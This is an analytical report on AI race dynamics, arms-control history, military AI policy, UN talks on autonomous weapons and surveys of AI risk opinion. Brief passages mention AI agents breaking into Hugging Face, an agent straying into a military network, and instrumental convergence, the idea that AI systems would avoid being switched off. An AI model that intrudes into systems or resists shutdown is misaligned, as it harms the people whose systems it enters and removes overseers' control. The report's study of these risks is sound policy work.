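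Satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, corrected the error in 1961. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies' estimate that September, gave the Soviet Union 10 to 25 long-range missile launchers and forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963, a range that included the true figure. The Air Force still forecast 250. The estimate also counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, so America's allies faced a greater Soviet missile threat than the United States did.

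Governments could easily make similar mistakes about AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are often wrong. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings's warning that a state could fake an advance in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying it. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which anyone can test, so in that respect AI is easier to assess than Soviet missiles were. But those tests don't show what the companies' secret models can do, and the secret models matter most in a race to superintelligence.

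### When one side holds back

The United States did not hold back in either of these races, so they can't show whether a rival would have exploited restraint. The dispute over the hydrogen bomb offers closer evidence. In 1949 several leading American scientists advised against developing it, but President Harry Truman went ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet version, later wrote that Stalin would have continued whatever the Americans did, because he would have seen restraint as a trick or a weakness.

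Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, draws a similar conclusion about missiles. He cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued in the 1970s that the United States was not the main cause of its arms race with the Soviet Union. If Wohlstetter was right, American restraint would probably have led to little Soviet restraint. But the Soviet Union would also have had its own reasons for building missiles, and American speed would not have set its pace.

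Biological weapons provide the best evidence that when one side gives up a weapon, its rival builds it. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Three years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme and employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian laboratories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

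Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States that year, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. If their leaders believed the same, the Soviet Union was also racing against a programme that didn't exist, and inspections of American laboratories might have weakened its reasons for cheating. The Soviet Union gained little from the violation, because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up superintelligence might have no such protection if a rival cheated and the technology proved as decisive as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects.

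Rivals have also held back together without a formal agreement. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) gives the examples of anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, which the United States and the Soviet Union both showed restraint in deploying during the Cold War. It also cites James Morrow's study of how states followed the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." This supports Dario Amodei's view that a country cannot slow down for long on its own, but it also suggests that states keep limits partly because they fear retaliation.

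Restraint of this kind can end by accident. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War until German crews bombed central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. An autonomous weapon that attacked the wrong target could set off a similar escalation, and its owner might struggle to prove the attack was a mistake.

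A formal offer of joint restraint can look like an attempt to keep an advantage. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. One of the 43 works on nuclear lessons for AI reviewed in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it thought the Americans wanted to preserve their dominance. The same work argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then the two superpowers could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb. If the comparison holds, China may be more willing to accept limits on AI once it has caught up with the United States, but that is when American leaders will be most afraid of being overtaken.

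### Why some bans hold

Lamberth and Scharre argue that governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it is. A ban is more likely to hold if its wording is clear, states can comply with it and check that others do, and few countries have to agree. Nuclear weapons are far more destructive than chemical weapons, yet most states have given up only the latter, because nuclear weapons are much more valuable to the governments that have them.

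The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers fits this pattern. Campaigners feared that cheap lasers would soon blind large numbers of soldiers, and a Chinese company was already advertising a laser that could damage eyesight. The protocol prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power. It provides for no inspections, but Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success so far. Armies lost little by accepting it, because they may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and they can usually shoot a soldier who is close enough to blind. They also did not yet rely on blinding lasers, whereas some already rely on autonomous weapons to shoot down missiles.

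Anti-personnel land mines were already in wide use when more than 120 states signed a treaty against them in 1997. Campaigners persuaded governments that the mines' military value was small compared with the harm they did to civilians. Over 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. Members report on the destruction of their stocks but face no routine inspections. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the treaty's success partly to its simplicity, since it bans the mines in all circumstances.

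In 2025, however, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, these governments thought they might need mines, even though mines had not become much more effective. A state that signs a ban on autonomous drones in peacetime could also change its mind if it later thought it might need them.

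The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the strongest counterexample to the claim that bans on useful weapons fail. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. The treaty had only two parties at first, and it covered a whole class of missiles, whether their warheads were conventional or nuclear, so inspectors did not have to find out what each one carried. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it.

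Lamberth and Scharre suggest a similar rule for autonomous weapons. Nobody can tell from outside whether a small armed drone selects its own targets, so states could ban all small armed drones. Such a ban would be easier to verify, but armies would have to give up far more, including drones whose targets people select.

Bans can also fail because their drafters wrongly predict how a technology will develop. Before the First World War, European powers banned poison gas only if it was fired in projectiles, so it was technically legal for Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. A limit on the computing power used to train AI could leave a similar gap, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research.

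### Counting software

The evidence that inspections work comes mostly from nuclear weapons. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two other major arms agreements since 1945 that had them, the chemical weapons treaty and an abandoned agreement on conventional forces in Europe. Under the chemical weapons treaty, states have declared 97 production facilities, and Scher and colleagues report that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Members can also demand an inspection of a suspected secret site, but none had done so, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The treaty is therefore better evidence that inspectors can check declared sites than that they can find secret ones.

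Inspection is also difficult because a state can change a weapon's software after the inspectors leave. A drone might wait for an operator's approval during the inspection, then attack without approval after an update the next day. Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that would monitor a weapon's software continuously and report any change. But if an army installed a routine update just before a crisis, the alert could make its rival think the army was preparing to cheat or attack.

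They are more hopeful about controls on chips, because training the most capable models requires thousands of chips, so a state that smuggled in a few hundred would gain little. These controls are much less effective after training, because running a finished model takes far less computing power and anyone who obtains a copy can use it. Inspectors would therefore have to detect a forbidden model during training. Baker thinks that, with preparation, verifying limits on AI need be no harder than the nuclear verification that states have already managed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes this view but notes that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has gaps.

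In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, Maas draws lessons from nuclear history that depend less on inspections. He argues that shared norms can slow the spread of weapons and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. But he expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to accidents, which states could not prevent just by obeying a treaty.

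It is uncertain how much these cases prove, partly because people choose the ones that suit their argument. Belfield and Ruhl picked two races in which fear of a rival was exaggerated, though they accept that not all crash programmes are mistakes. An accelerationist could pick the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet biological programme instead. The verdict on a case can also depend on the definition of success. Lamberth and Scharre count the ban on biological weapons as a success, as does *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), although one of the first states to sign the ban violated it for about twenty years. The ban has succeeded if its aim was to keep such weapons out of wars, but not if it was to stop states from making them.

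Nuclear history may also be a poor guide to a technology that private companies build and sell for thousands of civilian purposes. Hatz accepts that the differences are large but argues that failed comparisons can still be useful, because they can show in advance which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Morrow's 48 wars are a larger sample than the few famous cases, but they show how states behaved during war, while a treaty on frontier AI would have to restrain what states build in peacetime.

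## Government policies and international votes

Governments describe AI as both a race and a danger. Their orders, agreements and votes are better evidence of their intentions than their speeches, although some of these acts bind them far more than others. The United States has given its armed forces detailed orders to move fast, and a defence minister's order with a deadline can change what officers do within a month. Most other states have voted for rules on autonomous weapons, but the United Nations resolutions on the subject are not binding, and these states cannot impose the rules on the countries most likely to build the weapons.

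### The Pentagon's orders

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy memo telling the armed forces to become "AI-first". He set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, and wanted the first demonstrations by July. In one, Swarm Forge, combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents that help plan campaigns and manage battles, including the steps that lead to a strike. A third gives commercial chatbots to the department's roughly three million soldiers and civilian staff.

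Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers could no longer forbid legal uses. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing such terms.

The 30-day target leaves little time for testing. Suppose a company releases a new model every two months and a thorough military evaluation takes three. If soldiers wait for the evaluation, they will always use a model that its maker has already replaced. If they get the model after 30 days, the evaluators will have had only a third of the time they need. That may be acceptable for software that sorts invoices, but it is harder to defend for an agent that proposes targets, because a rare fault might not appear until an enemy finds a way to trigger it.

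To remove obstacles, Hegseth created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks from AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. His order relies on the accelerationists' argument about the harm done by delay. Unlike Marc Andreessen, Hegseth doesn't dismiss the danger of imperfect alignment, but he judges it smaller than the risk of moving too slowly, without estimating either.

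The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Even a weapon with a human out of the loop might satisfy the directive if senior officials agreed that the limits its commander set before launch reflected enough human judgement for the task.

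Those officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

Hegseth's memo did not replace the directive, and the terms OpenAI published from its own Pentagon contract in late February 2026 still cited the 2023 version. Because the directive is department policy rather than a statute, a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress, and the new board seems to have power over it too. Congress requires the department to report any change to its defence committees within 30 days, which helps legislators notice a weaker rule but does not let them prevent one.

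### Congress, the president and the companies

Only a statute would prevent a defence secretary from changing the limits. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill people without human authorisation and from letting AI launch a nuclear weapon. The bill's effect would depend largely on what counts as "authorisation". It would change little if a commander's approval of a drone patrol along a road counted as authorisation for every attack the drone made there.

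Supporters of such limits hoped to put them into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They had not succeeded by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to include them in the 2027 bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). The proposals are therefore evidence of what some members of Congress want, but they do not yet bind the Pentagon.

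The administration's public statements fit its orders. In September, after Dario Amodei called for pacing AI development, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that AI was a race the United States could not lose. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava, which took Meink's remarks from Politico, reported that Donald Trump shares this view and considers the fears unfounded because people will keep control of advanced AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that an AI that breaks into other systems is as dangerous to the Pentagon as to any other organisation. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries asked for a law to introduce new reviews and keep human judgement at the centre of autonomous systems' decisions.

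On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

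The vow and the accord are compatible because a company that finds the accord too slow can leave it. An outside auditor might still help by finding a fault that a company had missed or chosen not to disclose. But the accord deals with how companies govern themselves and gives the auditor no say over how the armed forces use a finished model. Hegseth's deadlines also still apply.

### China's narrow ban

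China's leaders also want military AI quickly. Chinese strategists expect wars to become "intelligentised", meaning that AI will be used throughout command, intelligence and weapons. In 2017 the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to apply it to military command and equipment. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

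Chinese diplomats have supported a ban on autonomous weapons since 2018. At first they proposed to forbid the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development. In a 2022 paper, they described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can learn to behave in ways its makers did not expect.

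Because a weapon must have all five features to count, the ban would cover almost nothing. The drone that hunts supply trucks with nobody involved after launch would be exempt if its makers added a radio command to recall it, because someone could then stop it. It would be exempt even if nobody was monitoring the radio. Armies have little use for a weapon with all five features anyway, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. China can therefore promise to give up autonomous weapons, as it defines them, without cancelling any programme that is likely to matter.

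In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is valuable, though narrow. They created no inspections to check it, but neither government gains much by breaking it, since a leader who hands that decision to software gives up his own power over it.

In September 2026, after Trump and Xi met, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a new forum for talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel could be useful if an American AI agent strayed into a Chinese military network and Washington needed to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. It does not limit either country's models or weapons. The two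 governments have so far committed only to talk, and Amodei's proposals for agreements with China go much further.

### Russia, Israel, Ukraine and Europe

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Russian diplomats have since argued that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons and have opposed a new treaty. Israel makes a similar legal argument and adds that such weapons might spare civilians by being more precise.

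Ukraine has the most pressing reason to want fully autonomous weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, who became its defence minister in January 2026, had told the Associated Press three years earlier that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". A government under invasion will probably care much less about a future arms race than about a weapon that could help it now.

European governments differ more in how tightly they would restrict autonomous weapons than in whether to restrict them. Austria is among the strongest supporters of a treaty, and in 2024 its foreign minister compared the moment to the one physicist Robert Oppenheimer faced with the atomic bomb. France and Germany have proposed banning weapons that work completely outside human control and regulating the rest. This would still let their armies buy many weapons that campaigners want to prohibit.

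At a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding set of principles, Reuters reported. The principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and proper testing. The United States and China did not endorse them, though both were among the roughly 60 countries that endorsed the first summit's declaration in The Hague in 2023. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments in A Coruña faced a prisoner's dilemma because they feared restricting themselves while Russia and China moved fast. The principles did not require any country to give up a weapon, so a government that refused to endorse them is unlikely to accept a treaty that does.

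### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament, and all 193 member states can vote in it. The committee has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The UN published the 2023 votes, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported the next two in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The latest count comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

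| Year | For | Against | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | A report on what states think |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | Talks in New York open to every state |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | Finished elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | Negotiations on rules |

Small changes in the vote count mean little. The same resolution received 156 votes in favour in committee and 164 when the full General Assembly voted a month later, in December 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). It is more telling that support stayed level while the requests grew stronger. Governments that had asked for a report in 2023 were willing to ask for negotiations three years later.

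The countries voting against changed more than the vote totals did. In 2023 Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, while China, Israel and North Korea were among the eight that abstained. In 2026 the opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. North Korea had boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo the week before the Geneva conference opened.

The United States also changed its position on military AI in general. It voted for a resolution on the subject in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, which passed by 166 votes to five, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The administration had changed between the votes, while the technology had changed much less. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts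 by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Another president could reverse the vote, but a treaty takes years to negotiate and must last through several presidencies.

A vote against a resolution can also be a poor guide to what a government does. In 2025 the Assembly demanded human control and oversight over AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to nine with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel among the opponents. Yet the United States, Britain and France had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and the United States had repeated the promise with China. The three governments evidently objected more to other states making demands about their arsenals than to human control itself.

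### A week in Geneva

The General Assembly can call for negotiations, but the talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 convention has 128 member states and five protocols, including one on blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Agreement is difficult when any member can block it, even if none is determined to do so. If each of the 128 members independently had a one per cent chance of objecting to a text, the chance that none would object is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. Governments follow their allies, so the true figure could be higher. But five states were already on record against negotiations, so a text that committed everyone to a treaty had very little chance of being adopted.

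An expert group had spent three years on preparatory work. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* gives the group's mandate for 2026 as formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a later meeting that it had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report gave members an agreed text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* described the text as a first step towards treaty talks.

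In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that an expert group negotiate a new protocol in 2027, over three sessions totalling 25 days, and deliver a draft that year. The old mandate had allowed only ten days of talks in 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, notes that the proposal did not specify any prohibitions; the seven states left the question of what to ban for later.

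The convention's review conference opened on 16 November. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. By Thursday evening delegates had put every important part of the proposal in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a more detailed account of the last night's closed-door talks than the news agencies do, though he is not neutral because he works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The supporters first gave up the word "protocol", which would have meant a binding text, and settled for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At around two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus,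 an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the supporters had dropped the second phrase and replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate".

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Løvold names both Russia and the United States in his headline but attributes the final refusal to Russia. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says that activists accused military powers, including both countries, of blocking stronger language, and that advocacy groups blamed the week's obstruction largely on Russia. The conference's president said only that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss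 broadcaster RTS.

These accounts are compatible. Several states opposed a binding treaty, and Russia fought hardest over the final wording. By then the treaty's supporters had already conceded the main point, because the text on offer at two o'clock would not have committed any state to a treaty. Nobody can tell whether the United States would have accepted that text if Russia had, because under the consensus rule a state that shares an objection can let another state make it.

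The Turkish broadcaster Anews reported that the conference gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the weapons, complained that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year. The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one because the group must now draft an instrument, not just its elements. But a state that doesn't want to be bound by the instrument can wait until 2028 to object.

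Supporters could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as governments did with land mines. They could also use the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons after the Assembly had launched negotiations by majority vote, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage banks and smaller armies from dealing in them and might in time make their use shameful, but it would not stop Russia from using them in Ukraine. The seven states must therefore choose between a strong text and the participation of the main military powers. In November they accepted a weak text to keep those powers involved.

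### Separate rules for civilian and military AI

A government's vote on autonomous weapons is a poor guide to how fast it wants civilian AI to advance. New Zealand was one of the seven states that proposed negotiating a treaty on these weapons, but in its 2025 AI strategy it chose "light-touch" regulation, without a separate AI law, because it wanted businesses to adopt AI faster. A minister can consistently support letting banks try out new models and oppose any army's freedom to let a model choose whom to kill.

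China's government controls what AI tells citizens much more tightly than what AI may do in a war. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules since 2023, and many must pass a security assessment before launch. The army works under no comparable public restrictions, and the ban that Chinese diplomats support would hardly affect it.

The European Union's AI Act also separates civilian from military AI. It puts binding duties on companies that sell risky civilian systems but exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, largely because national governments remain responsible for defence. A program that screens job applicants in Vienna must therefore meet requirements that don't apply to a military program that selects targets. Austria nevertheless wants an international treaty on weapons that use such targeting programs, so the exemption doesn't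 reflect indifference to them.

In the United States, Hegseth's 30-day target ties military AI more closely to civilian development. The armed forces are supposed to have American companies' new models about a month after release, whatever the state of the weapons talks, so a slowdown at the companies would also slow the Pentagon's supply. An American official who wants the fastest possible military AI therefore has a reason to oppose slowing civilian development, even if he would accept a ban on some weapons.

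## Surveys of AI researchers and the public

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is. Far more Americans want it to advance slowly and carefully than want it to speed up, though the size of that majority depends on how pollsters word the question. People's opinions about autonomous weapons also change when they imagine another country building them first.

### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

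The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to her *FAQ* for AI Impacts. The group published the latest in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

For that edition, Grace and her colleagues emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in one of six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About one in ten answered, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The analysis covers 1,580 of the respondents, because some invitations had gone to the wrong people. The frontier companies now publish less of their research there, so the survey probably underrepresents their employees.

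Insiders who speak out in other ways, such as by signing the letter on pacing, are often worried, but they are self-selected. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that too many came from safety teams, so the interviews can't show what a typical engineer at these companies thinks.

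The low response rate is a more general problem. The 2023 edition had a slightly higher rate, 15 per cent, but a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. If half of the tenth who answered in 2024 put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, but only 30 per cent of the others would have, the share among everyone invited would be 32 per cent. In 2023 Grace's team looked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. But the team had no answers from non-respondents, so it couldn't compare how worried they were with how worried respondents were.

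### Estimates of extinction risk

In the most quoted question, researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2024 the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the median had been 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent a year earlier.

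The mean rose by only two points, so the doubled median may overstate the rise in fear. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 as soon as half of them say 10 or more. In 2024, 51 per cent did, counting all three versions of the question.

AI researchers' answers varied with the wording of the question. In 2023 some researchers estimated the risk that people's inability to control AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment, and their median was 10 per cent. The median for AI causing this in any way was 5 per cent, though a broader cause must be at least as likely as a narrower one it includes. Forecasts of progress were also inconsistent. In 2024 researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, even though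 machines that can do every task can also do every job. Researchers may still be right that the risk is serious, but their exact percentages deserve little weight.

The question also combines two very different futures, so a researcher who expects machines to take over government peacefully and one who expects them to kill everyone could both answer 20 per cent.

Before a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 per cent. People who attend such an event are unlikely to be typical, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

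Even among the AI Impacts respondents, a quarter put the risk at 1 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The disagreement may matter less than he suggests for deciding how fast to develop AI. On the earlier example figures, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If we treat the whole estimate as a risk of extinction, someone who says 1 per cent should accept the delay if it would remove more than 7.5 per cent of that risk, and someone who says 10 per cent should accept it if it would remove more than 0.75 per cent. The decision depends on how much a year would reduce the risk, and the estimates don't show how much researchers think it would.

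A reader of Hanania's post points out that some researchers may give low estimates of AI risk because they expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI, in which case their optimism would not be an argument against restricting it.

### Why experts disagree

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk?*, a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Field found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

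If sceptics have read less about AI risk, their scepticism may be the reason. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and a sceptic may ignore the literature because it seems a waste of time. The Forecasting Research Institute tested the effect of familiarity more directly in 2023, when it had 11 worried people and 11 sceptics study and debate AI risk for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. More familiarity with the arguments is therefore unlikely to end the disagreement by itself.

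In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, others called the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little is known for an estimate. An average leaves out this third group, though their answer may be the most defensible.

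### Researchers on speed and weapons

In the 2023 survey, researchers also said what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. They agreed much more about safety research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports broad support for giving it higher priority. About two thirds of the researchers expected good outcomes from very advanced AI to be more likely than bad ones, but a person who expects AI to turn out well can still want precautions if they find a 10 per cent chance of disaster unacceptable.

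Newer surveys suggest more support for slowing down, but they are weak evidence that opinion has changed. Cybernews, a technology site, surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and almost 40 per cent wanted frontier AI to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. Some of the difference may come from counting "stopping" together with "slowing". With only 103 respondents, the Cybernews result would have a margin of error of about nine points either way even if they had been picked at random. Nearly two thirds of the same respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but almost half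 expected AI's long-term effect to be good.

The AI Impacts surveys contain little about military uses of AI. In 2023, about 73 per cent of researchers thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make things like engineered viruses deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. This finding is about terrorists and does not show what researchers think of an army using AI as intended.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts typically see how the others answered and can revise their own answers in later rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They placed weapons and cyberattacks, as well as competitive dynamics (which include racing), among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm within five years. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual.

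The forecast is a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because the study's examples of a catastrophe include a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Taken literally, the forecast implies a very high chance of catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent, though in fact the risks overlap.

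### Americans on speed

In 2025 the pollster Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in AI, asked Americans to choose between two priorities for the government. It could keep rules on AI safety and data security and accept slower progress, or put speed first and accept fewer of those rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Even among Republicans, 79 per cent chose the rules.

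Gallup's question combines AI safety with data security, so someone who worries about leaked bank details would pick the same answer as someone who fears extinction. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people wanted. In the same survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent must have wanted both rules and a US lead, a position closest to acceleration with rules.

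Several pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026, after Dario Amodei and other executives had called for pacing AI development. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults, as The Straits Times reports in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Kommersant's *Politico* summarises a poll that the firm Public First ran for Politico. The progressive firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

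| Poll of Americans | Cautious answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if slower: 80% | Go as fast as possible, even with fewer rules: 9% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Safe and responsible development matters more: 73% | Staying ahead of the world matters more: 23% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence: 68% | Oppose it: 25% |
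| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast: 64% | Too slowly: 8% |
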